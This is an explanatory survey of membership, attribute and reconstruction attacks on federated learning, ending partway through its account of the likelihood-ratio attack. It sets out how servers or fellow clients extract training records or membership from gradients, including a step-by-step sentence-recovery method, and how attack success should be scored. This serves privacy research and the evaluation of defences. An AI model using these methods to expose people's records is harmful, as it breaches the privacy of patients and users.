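# Membership and attribute inference attacks on federated learning, and how their success is measured

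## Federated learning and what an attacker can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering that data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting update to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates into a shared global model and sends it back to clients for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They argued that the method lowers privacy risk because a phone uploads only a correction to the model, not its owner's photos or messages. But they also noted in a footnote that if a model takes simple word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of a gradient sent by a phone reveal exactly which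 words its owner has typed.

Updates and finished models both depend on the training records, so anyone who can inspect either may be able to infer information about those records. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a known record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to infer a sensitive field of a training record whose other fields they already know. The success of either attack depends heavily on the attacker's position and prior knowledge, so a success rate means little without those details.

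### One round of training

A neural network or regression model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $w$. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts a given record. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps, computing each gradient on a small random batch of records.

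*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round in five steps. The server picks the participating clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each client computes an update, then the server combines the updates and uses the result to change the global model. McMahan and colleagues introduced the two basic algorithms, FedSGD and FedAvg, which differ in what the client does.

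In FedSGD, client $k$ calculates the average gradient $g_k$ over its $n_k$ records at the current weights and sends that gradient to the server. The server takes a weighted average and makes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of records across all participating clients, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A hospital with 3,000 records has three times the weight of one with 1,000.

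In FedAvg, short for federated averaging, the client does more of the work. It starts from $w_t$, splits its records into batches of size $B$, and takes an SGD step on each batch, going through its whole dataset $E$ times. It then returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and the server averages the weights themselves:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

A hospital with 3,000 records that uses batches of 50 and makes five passes over its data takes 300 steps before it reports back to the server. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to take many local steps because communication was the bottleneck on phones, and in their experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. If every client takes a single step on all of its data at once, FedAvg produces the same global model as FedSGD.

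A server that receives weights instead of gradients can still recover information about a client's gradients by subtracting the weights it sent out from the weights that come back. After one local step, the difference is $-\eta g_k$, and dividing by $-\eta$ gives the client's exact gradient. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a demonstration on hand-drawn sketches, compared a gradient recovered this way with the one inside the client and found a mean squared difference of 0.0. After 300 steps, the server can recover only the sum of 300 gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. This makes any one record's contribution harder to isolate, though every gradient in the sum still comes from the client's data.

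### Hospitals and phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo federations, which typically join 2 to 100 organisations, from cross-device federations, which can draw on as many as $10^{10}$ phones or other devices and typically use 50 to 5,000 of them in a round. In a cross-silo federation, the server can address a hospital by name, and the hospital is nearly always online and can take part in every round, so an attacker may see many updates computed from the same patients. A phone will probably contribute only once to a given training task, and the system does not look devices up by identity. The difference matters because Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, found that repeated updates on the same data were a key factor in making membership inference more accurate.

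Federated learning was first applied to phones, and Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known example. Medical records suit the cross-silo form. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) notes that the total number of patients may be large while their records are spread across health systems that cannot easily pool them. For example, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used federated learning to train a logistic regression on Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict death within a year of surgery (*Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*).

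Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work with federations of this kind and found limited adoption, partly because of privacy regulation and a lack of trust between the parties. Some federations rely on legal contracts or a central coordinator to establish that trust. A contract may well deter a hospital from tampering with the training, but it does much less to stop one from studying what it receives.

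Federated data are also usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that each client's records don't look like a random sample from the pooled data. Avent and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Two hospitals may see different mixes of diagnoses (label skew) or patients of different ages (feature skew), they may attach different diagnoses to the same symptoms, or one may hold far more records. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) counts non-IID data among the conditions that make membership inference easier, since an attacker can exploit the differences between clients. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that predicts a patient's age from brain data, which leaked more when the clients' data were skewed.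 Most experiments, however, create non-IID clients by dividing an existing public dataset according to its labels. Real federations probably mix several kinds of skew, and it is uncertain how well the results of these experiments apply to them.

### What the attacker wants to learn

Suppose several hospitals train a model to predict whether patients will survive the year after an operation. Each record holds a patient's age, sex, medication, diagnosis and outcome. In membership inference, the attacker has one patient's record and tries to determine whether it is in a particular hospital's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if the hospitals trained only on cancer patients, anyone whose record is in the training set has had cancer. In attribute inference, the attacker has every field of the record except the diagnosis and tries to infer it.

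Let $D$ be the training data and $O$ everything the attacker observes of the training or the model. In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record $z$ and decides from $z$ and $O$ whether $z \in D$. In attribute inference, the attacker has a record in $D$ that consists of known fields $v$ and a hidden field $a$, and estimates $a$ from $v$ and $O$.

An attacker can guess a hidden field correctly even if the model leaks nothing. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) points out that the fields of a record are often correlated, so someone who knows a patient's age and medication may guess the diagnosis from those alone. Nasr and colleagues count as leakage only what an attacker learns from the model and could not have learned from other models trained on other data from the same population. By this definition,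 a model that links a drug to a disease leaks information about a patient only if the attacker's guess about her improves because her record was in the training set.

Related attacks have other targets. Property inference looks for a trait of a whole batch or dataset, such as a characteristic that a hospital's patients share. Source inference identifies which client holds a given training record. If the clients are hospitals, this reveals where the patient was treated. Reconstruction recovers training records without starting from a candidate record.

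Reconstruction has recently become possible for a fellow client as well as for the server. In November 2026 Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that one participant in the joint training of a language model can recover whole sentences from the others. The attacker compares two successive global models, which gives the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ clients, and removes its own gradient $G_{\text{adv}}$:

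$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{adv}}}{c-1}$$

The remainder is the average gradient of everyone else. In many language models, this gradient directly shows which tokens (words or pieces of words) occurred in the text. The attacker then uses a search to combine these tokens into candidate sentences, computes the gradient each sentence would have produced, and accepts those whose gradients fit the remainder at a consistent scale. The attacker subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients to uncover fainter ones and repeats the process.

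With four clients holding 32 short film reviews each and a small model, Pythia-160M, the method recovered 100 of 128 sentences word for word. The first pass found 51 of them, and repeated subtraction found the rest. Recovery was higher with less text, between 90.6% and 100% when each of the four clients held eight very short texts. The headline figure of 80.2% of sentences is for large combined updates, which hold up to four times as many tokens as the model has internal dimensions. Earlier methods recovered no complete sentences in the same tests. Recovery approaches zero as more text enters each round, and every level of random noise that the researchers added stopped the attack entirely. The full attack works on only one family of model designs. On GPT-2, which is outside that family, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exact.

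Shrikanth and colleagues describe the target as FedAvg, but in their main set-up each client sends a raw gradient computed at the shared weights, which is FedSGD in the original terminology. They also report unchanged recovery across 20 configurations that varied the number of local steps and the learning rate. This is easiest to explain if the weights move little during local training, because the sum of the local gradients is then close to a multiple of the first gradient.

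A membership attack can also target a record, a person or a client. A record-level attack tests whether one document, such as a discharge summary, was used in training. A person-level attack tests whether any of a patient's records were used, so a patient with ten admissions gives the attacker ten chances to find out. A client-level attack tests whether a given phone or hospital contributed at all. On phones, each client corresponds to roughly one person, so a defence that hides any one client's update also protects the phone's owner. A hospital is one client with thousands of patients, and its participation is often public knowledge, so the defence needs to protect individual patients. Avent and colleagues recognise this and suggest guarantees for individual users within each organisation.

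### Where the attacker sits

A passive attacker, also called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the training protocol and only analyses what it legitimately receives. Passive attacks are hard to detect because they don't change the training. An active attacker alters models, updates or data so that training leaks more. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, a client changes its weights to raise the loss on a candidate record, then uploads them. If another client holds that record, its next local training abruptly lowers the loss again; otherwise the loss changes only gradually.

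The attacker's position determines what they can analyse. One defence, secure aggregation, affects several rows of the table below. It is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

| Attacker | What it sees | Side knowledge usually assumed | How realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | All rounds, with each client's individual update; only the sum under secure aggregation | A candidate record, the training settings, and data from the same distribution; in stronger tests, some known members | Realistic among institutions that do not use secure aggregation; on phones, secure aggregation and brief participation narrow the view |
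| Fellow client | The global model in every round it joins, and from this the combined update of the others | A candidate record, plus its own records as data from a similar distribution; sometimes known members | Realistic among hospitals, which join round after round; a phone sees few rounds |
| Colluding server and clients | Everything the server sees, plus the colluders' own updates, which it can subtract from a secure sum | As for the server, plus all data of the colluding clients | Needs a conspiracy among institutions; easier if the server can enrol clients that it controls |
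| Outsider querying the finished model | One snapshot, and usually only its predictions | A candidate record and data from the same distribution | Open to anyone who can use the model, but many hospital federations keep the model to themselves |

Nasr and colleagues measured the gap between the first two rows using DenseNet, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-100 collection of small photographs. They tested passive attackers on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. The server, which saw each client's updates individually, was right in 79.2% of cases, while a fellow client, which saw only the averaged updates, was right in 72.2%. Averaging therefore reduced the attack's accuracy by only 7 percentage points.

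Collusion matters mainly because it undoes averaging. If a secure sum covers ten clients and nine of them work with the server, subtracting their updates reveals the tenth client's update. The secure aggregation protocol in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) accounts for users who collude with each other and with the server. An eavesdropper on the network could also intercept updates on their way to the server. Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi (2024), in *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*, name encrypted communication, a standard measure, as the remedy.

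Large phone systems already restrict what the server sees. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes secure aggregation with thousands of clients per round, which Google has used to train Gboard's language models. Gboard has since adopted the system described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs inside protected server hardware can decrypt. The operator sees only the results these programs release, not gradients or raw data. The results are released with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change them. An attacker at the server therefore sees only a series of released models. This protection depends on the hardware. Avent and colleagues warned against such an arrangement in 2019, arguing that if the hardware fails,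 it is better to have sent it gradients than raw examples. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known limitations.

An attacker's side knowledge deserves as much scrutiny as its position in the system. Membership inference by definition assumes that the attacker has a candidate record, as an employer or an insurer plausibly might. The attacker can often also get data from the same distribution, since public datasets exist for many tasks and a hospital attacking others in the federation has its own patients' records. It can use such data to train shadow models, which imitate the target model, and observe how they respond to members and non-members.

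It is a much stronger assumption that the attacker already knows some members. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues on finished CIFAR-100 models, the attacker knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training images and used them as examples of members. Bai and colleagues doubt that an attacker could get a victim's records where privacy rules are strict, as in medicine. Li and colleagues argue that a limited attacker gives a realistic picture of the risk, but that a very well-informed one helps to estimate the worst case that a defence has to withstand.

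### Why training leaves a trace

The Danish and Norwegian registries trained a logistic regression, and for this type of model the cause of leakage fits on one line. For a record with features $x$ and an outcome $y$ that is 0 or 1, the model predicts a probability $p$. The gradient of the usual loss on that record is

$$(p - y)\,x$$

This is the record multiplied by the prediction error. A client's gradient is an average of such terms. If one entry of $x$ marks a rare diagnosis and only one patient in the batch has it, the matching entry of the gradient is non-zero because of that patient alone. McMahan's example of the typed words works the same way.

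The error term can also reveal membership, because training moves $p$ towards $y$ for records in the training set, which lowers their loss and shrinks their gradients. A record outside the set benefits only as far as it resembles those inside. Nasr and colleagues observed that, in a neural network trained on shopping records, the gradients of members became smaller during training and those of non-members did not. An attacker can therefore take an unusually low loss or a small gradient as a sign of membership.

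The sign is stronger when the model can fit individual records more closely. A regression with twenty weights and thousands of patients can learn only general patterns, but a network with millions of weights can also memorise, which means fitting details that are peculiar to one record and don't help with any other. When memorisation makes a model clearly better on its training data than on new data, the model is overfitted, and even its predictions reveal which records are members.

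A model that generalises well can still leak information about its training data. The DenseNet classifier was right on 82% of new CIFAR-100 images, the best result on that dataset at the time. An attacker who saw only the finished model's predictions could hardly tell members from non-members, with an accuracy of 54.5% against 50% for guessing. With the weights, which allow the attacker to compute gradients, accuracy rose to 74.3%. For AlexNet, an older network, the predictions alone already gave 74.6%, and the gradients added less than one percentage point. Access to the weights therefore helped most where the predictions revealed little. Nasr and colleagues attribute DenseNet's leakage to its size, because a ResNet with a similar gap between training and test performance leaked less and had 1.7 million weights, compared with DenseNet's 25.6 million. ResNet and DenseNet also differ in other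 ways, so size is only a plausible explanation.

In FedAvg, each client trains its model alone before the server averages the models, and this averaging can reduce overfitting. McMahan and colleagues trained two models separately on 600 handwritten digits each, with 20 passes over the data, which was about when the models began to overfit their small datasets. When both models had started from the same weights, their average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Other clients receive only the averaged model, whereas a server without secure aggregation receives each client's model before averaging.

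## How attack success is scored

In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking server guessed membership correctly in 79.2% of cases. A patient whom such an attacker labels a member may have a higher or lower chance than that of being in the training set, depending on how the attacker's mistakes divide between members and non-members and on what share of the candidates are members. Accuracy measures neither, so researchers have turned to other scores.

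### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined membership inference as a game, and later work uses it with small changes:

1. A tester draws a training set from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The tester flips a fair coin. On heads, the tester picks a record at random from the training set; on tails, from the population at large.
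3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model. It also knows the size of the training set and the distribution of the population.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, so any higher accuracy must come from the model. This is exactly true only because a record drawn from the population may also be in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, exclude such records from the non-members. An attacker could then do slightly better than half without the model by knowing which records are common, since common records are more likely to be in the training set and therefore excluded from the non-members. The difference is negligible in a large population.

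In a federated test, the attacker receives whatever information its position in the federation allows. The tester must also decide whose data determine membership. If the target is one hospital, a patient treated only at another hospital in the federation is a non-member, but she is a member if the target is the whole federation.

### From scores to metrics

Most attacks give each record a score, such as its loss with the sign reversed, and label the record a member if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more members but also mislabels more non-members. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members labeled as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members labeled as members.

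| Metric | What it measures | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all records, members and non-members, that the attacker labels correctly | 50% if half the records are members |
| Membership advantage | TPR minus FPR | 0 |
| Recall | Another name for TPR | Equal to the FPR |
| Precision | Share of the attacker's accusations that are right | The share of members among the candidates |
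| AUC | Area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold; equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member | 0.5 |
| TPR at low FPR | Share of members found when the threshold lets through very few non-members, for example 0.1% | Equal to the FPR, here 0.1% |

If half the test records are members, accuracy and advantage carry the same information:

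$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}, \qquad \text{advantage} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members, an accuracy of 79.2% is an advantage of 0.584. When the groups are unequal, an attack can have high accuracy without identifying any members. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports an attack on models of soybean genetics from a contest run by the US standards agency NIST. One client's labelled records were 13 members and 103 non-members. In validation on this client, the attack was 90.8% accurate, but calling all 116 records non-members would have been 88.8% accurate.

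### Why equal accuracy can hide different risks

Suppose two attacks are each tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The selective attack correctly identifies 1,000 members, wrongly labels 10 non-members as members, and has no information about the other records, which it labels as non-members. The diffuse attack has a weak signal about every record. It outputs only yes or no, and labels 5,495 members and 4,505 non-members as members. Each attack labels 10,990 of the 20,000 records correctly, for an accuracy of 54.95%, and has an AUC of 0.55.

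At an FPR of 0.1%, which allows 10 false accusations, the selective attack finds 10% of the members, or 1,000 patients. Someone using the diffuse attack has to discard nearly all of its accusations at random to get down to 10 false ones, which leaves about 12 correct ones. Its TPR is therefore 0.12%, barely better than the 0.1% expected from guessing. The 1,000 patients found by the selective attack have lost their privacy almost completely, while the diffuse attack poses little risk to any patient.

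Carlini and colleagues make this argument against average scores and show that it matters for real attacks. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and used another 25,000 as non-members. The attacker could query the finished model and called a photograph a member if its loss was low. This attack, which Yeom and colleagues had proposed, was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should have been most confident, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. The attack was good at identifying non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. An attack by Long and colleagues was less accurate, at 53.5%, but found more members at low false-positive rates.

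AUC has a similar weakness because it averages over all false-positive rates. More than half of the loss attack's AUC came from the part of the curve where the attacker mislabels over 50% of non-members as members, where the attack would be useless in practice. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make its low end visible. By this measure, their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) was about ten times as successful as earlier attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds the partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve, which depends less on the choice of a single threshold.

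Not every user of such a test needs a low FPR. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on tabular data, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out that most metrics focus on finding members, although detecting non-members is also relevant. They mention checking whether a model still contains a record that someone asked to have deleted. That check needs a reliable verdict of "non-member", so the loss attack's strength at high FPRs would be useful. For an employer or insurer looking for people with a disease, false accusations are the more important error.

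### When few of the candidates are members

The fair coin makes half the candidates members, and in practice the share is usually much lower. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a model trained on patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic. The non-members could be everyone else in the city. If a fraction $p$ of the candidates are members, the precision of the attack is

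$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \gamma \cdot \text{FPR}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of non-members for each member. The table applies this to the selective attack, with its TPR of 10% and FPR of 0.1%, and a list of 100,000 candidates.

| Share of members | Members found | Non-members accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
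| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The attack is equally good in all three rows, but its accusations are nearly certain to be right in the first and probably wrong in the last. To be right nine times out of ten when only 0.1% of the candidates are members, an attacker with the same TPR would need an FPR of about 0.001%. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a case with an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members for each member, where only about half of the accusations are right even though the advantage can be as high as 0.98.

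Precision has also been measured on models trained centrally on shopping records, using an attacker who could query the finished model and train similar ones. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the loss attack reached an advantage of 0.62 and a precision of 73%. Its FPR was about 37%, so with ten non-members for each member, the same error rates would give a precision of only 21%. A second attack, Morgan, also checks whether adding a little noise to a record raises its loss, and its thresholds are chosen to maximize precision. Its precision was 98.0% with equal numbers and 97.5% with ten non-members for each member. An attacker who names only the clearest cases can therefore identify members with high precision even when members are rare.

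A tester seldom knows what share of a real attacker's candidates are members. A hospital's former employee might have a list of its patients, most of whom are in the training set, while an insurer might test all its customers, few of whom are. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision because neither rate depends on this share. A reader who has both rates can calculate the precision for any given share of members.

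### How many records a test needs

A low FPR is difficult to measure because false positives are rare. If the true FPR is $f$, the chance that $n$ non-members produce no false positives is $(1-f)^n$, which drops below 5% once $f$ exceeds about $3/n$. A test with no false positives therefore shows only, at 95% confidence, that the FPR is below about $3/n$. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 non-members with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.001% requires about 300,000.

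If the attack makes some mistakes, even a large test leaves a fair amount of doubt about the FPR. With 10 false positives among 10,000 non-members, the measured FPR is 0.1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The estimate is also too low if the tester uses the same records to choose the threshold and to measure the FPR. Jayaraman and colleagues avoid this by choosing the threshold using a separate model trained on other data from the same population.

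Some recent federated experiments are much smaller than this. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) tests an attack in which an honest-but-curious server compares a text with the gradients that a client uploads. Each test uses 100 members from the current training batch and 100 non-members. The ROC curves show near-perfect separation, which is strong evidence that the attack works in this setting. But with 100 non-members, one false positive gives an FPR of 1%, and even with none, the true FPR could be as high as 3%. The results therefore cannot show how the attack performs at an FPR of 0.1%.

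The soybean data also have this problem for members. De Carvalho Bertoli measured TPR on the model of the client with 13 members and 103 non-members, so each member found adds 7.7 percentage points to the TPR and each false positive adds 0.97 points to the FPR. Against a model trained with weak differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 200$), the attack found 4 of the 13 members (30.8%) at an FPR of at most 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the TPR runs from 9% to 61%. If the attack wrongly flagged one non-member, which the 1% limit allows, the true FPR could be as high as about 5%. De Carvalho Bertoli therefore treats the result as evidence that some leakage remains, not as a precise estimate.

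These intervals treat every record as a separate trial. Strictly, the membership game trains a new model for each guess, but this is rarely practical. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that a reasonable estimate of TPR at low FPR would take too many models. Testers usually train one model or a few and try thousands of records on each. Results for records tested on the same model all depend on the same random factors, such as the starting weights and batch order, so an interval computed from the number of records alone can be too narrow.

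Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much these accidents matter. *United We Defend* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated clients, averages its results over five such runs. In one test without any defence, ten clients trained an image classifier on randomly divided CIFAR-100 data, and an attack that tracks the model's behaviour over the rounds had an AUC of 0.89 ± 0.02. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±0.025. The interval would be wider for a TPR at 0.1% FPR, which depends on a few non-members with unusually high scores.

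### The average record and the most vulnerable one

TPR at low FPR is still an average over the members in the test, so it can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defence called "name and shame". Instead of a model, it outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 if she is not, which reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, the attacker's TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence appears almost perfect. Adding more people to the dataset improves its score further, although her membership is still exposed.

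Ordinary models show a milder form of this. Aerni and colleagues trained classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and attacked their predictions with LiRA. Across all images, the attack had a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. They then measured each image separately, using 20,000 models, about half of them trained on it. For a single image, the TPR is the share of models trained on it that the attack correctly identifies, and the FPR is the share of the other models that it wrongly flags. At the same FPR, the TPR for the most vulnerable image was 99.9%. The most vulnerable images included people labelled "truck", a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. A model cannot learn the right label for such an image from other images, so it has to memorise it. Records of patients with unusual combinations of diagnoses may be similarly vulnerable.

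Few researchers can train 20,000 models, especially when each requires a complete federated training run. Measuring an FPR of $\alpha$ with $S$ models and $C$ records tested on each requires $S \times C$ to be much larger than $1/\alpha$. Aerni and colleagues reduce the number of models by inserting 500 canaries, artificial records that imitate the most vulnerable ones. With 64 models, each trained on a random half of the canaries, they obtain 32,000 guesses. Half of the guesses are about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives. Deliberately mislabeled images gave nearly the same ROC curve as the most vulnerable real image. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images instead gave a TPR of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

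The 4% and the 99.9% are both correct, but one describes the average case and the other the worst case. A hospital that wants to know how many of its patients an attacker could find needs the average, while a patient with a rare disease has more reason to ask about the worst case. A test on canaries approximates the worst case but doesn't measure how many real patients are close to it.

Results for vulnerable groups also need a false-positive rate. Pêra and colleagues tested records with a unique combination of identifying details, such as date of birth, gender and profession, on centrally trained models. One attack flagged all of these records as members in two of the three datasets. The published percentages are recall, and their table gives no false-positive rate. An attacker who called everyone a member would also score 100%, so these figures alone do not show how much the models leaked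 about these people.

### What recent federated papers report

Studies of attacks on federated learning from 2025 and 2026 have no common metric. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack by malicious clients and reports its success as accuracy. *Res-MIA* (2026), whose attack measures how a model's confidence falls as an image loses detail, relies mainly on AUC. It also reports the FPR at a TPR of 80%, the reverse of what Carlini and colleagues recommend. In its tests on a federated CIFAR-10 model, a simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.75 but wrongly flagged 38% of non-members when set to find 80% of members. If 1% of the candidates were members, only about 2% of those flagged would be members.

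| Work | Attacker | Metrics for the federated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Malicious clients | Accuracy |
| *Res-MIA* | Someone who queries the model | AUC, accuracy, FPR at 80% TPR |
| *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* | Server that sees a client's gradients | ROC curves, AUC |
| Pêra and colleagues | Outsider who queries the finished model | AUC |
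| De Carvalho Bertoli | Server that queries client models and colludes with one client | Accuracy; TPR at 1% and 3% FPR for one client's model |
| *United We Defend* | Server or fellow client that follows training over many rounds | AUC, TPR at 0.1% FPR |

Only *United We Defend* reports a true-positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false-positive rate (FPR). *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023), another federated study, also reports TPR at a fixed FPR, but the 0.1 in its "TPR@FPR 0.1" is a fraction, meaning 10%. That threshold allows a hundred times as many false positives as 0.1%.

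An accuracy from a balanced test determines the advantage, but not the TPR, FPR, precision or AUC. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the attacker finds 20% of members and accuses no non-members, or that it finds every member and accuses 80% of non-members. If 1% of the candidates are members, every accusation is right in the first case and about one in 80 is right in the second. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* found this problem in practice when trying to reproduce published attacks on CIFAR-100 models. The attacks' accuracy, precision and recall had not shown how often they accused non-members, and that rate was high even for a badly overfitted model.

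Two accuracies may not be comparable, because guessing can succeed at different rates. In the NIST contest, the attacker had to say which of four clients had trained on a record, or that none had, and random answers were right about 26% of the time. De Carvalho Bertoli's attack scored 53.4%, about twice that rate, on the 73 contest records when the models had no privacy protection. The paper describes this score as consistent with the 53% to 60% that it cites from Carlini and colleagues for attacks on standard datasets. But those attacks chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%, and 53.4% would be hardly better.

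## Membership inference from a model's predictions

A diagnostic model usually returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. An attacker who submits a patient's record and knows her true diagnosis can see the probability $p$ that the model gives that diagnosis, called the model's confidence. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, typically $-\log p$, and so raises the confidence. The attacker has to judge whether $p$ is higher than it would be in a model that never trained on this record. An outsider can try this on the finished global model, and a server without secure aggregation can also try it on the model each client returns.

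### Shadow models and the loss threshold

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the use of shadow models. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains shadow models on random parts of it.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with records it trained on and with records it did not, and labels the outputs "member" or "non-member".
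3. On these labelled outputs, the attacker trains a second model, the attack classifier, to predict membership from the output probabilities and the record's true class.
4. The attacker queries the target model with the candidate record and gives the output to the attack classifier.

The loss attack of Yeom and colleagues needs only a threshold, such as the model's average loss on its training data, and no shadow models. Pêra and colleagues describe variants that replace the loss with the highest probability in the output or with its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. Entropy ignores the true class, so a model that is completely confident in a wrong diagnosis would appear to have trained on the record. A modified entropy that includes the true class avoids this mistake.

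Both attacks treat all records alike, although some are harder to predict than others. A typical case of pneumonia can have a low loss in a model that wasn't trained on it, while an unusual case may still have a fairly high loss in a model that was. In 2019 Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore gave each record its own threshold, halfway between its average loss in shadow models trained with it and in those trained without it. Carlini and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, LiRA, on centrally trained image classifiers. The attacker could query the finished model and had 256 shadow models, trained on images from the same pool as the target model's training data.

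| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with an attack classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Using separate thresholds lowered average accuracy but identified far more members at a low false-positive rate. These 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest because later tests on better-trained models gave much lower scores.

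### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA compares the target's confidence on a record with two distributions, one for models that trained on the record and one for models that did not. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them include any given record. For each record, the attacker collects the confidence of every shadow model and converts it to a logit:

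$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Confidences pile up near 0 and 1, but their logits roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the logits of the models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2$, and another to the logits of the rest, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}^2$. The score is the ratio of the two densities at the target's logit:

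$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p);\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p);\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2\big)}$$

If $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker labels the record a member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate finds more members than a likelihood-ratio test. This holds exactly only for the true distributions over whole models, which LiRA approximates with Gaussians fitted to a single number per model.

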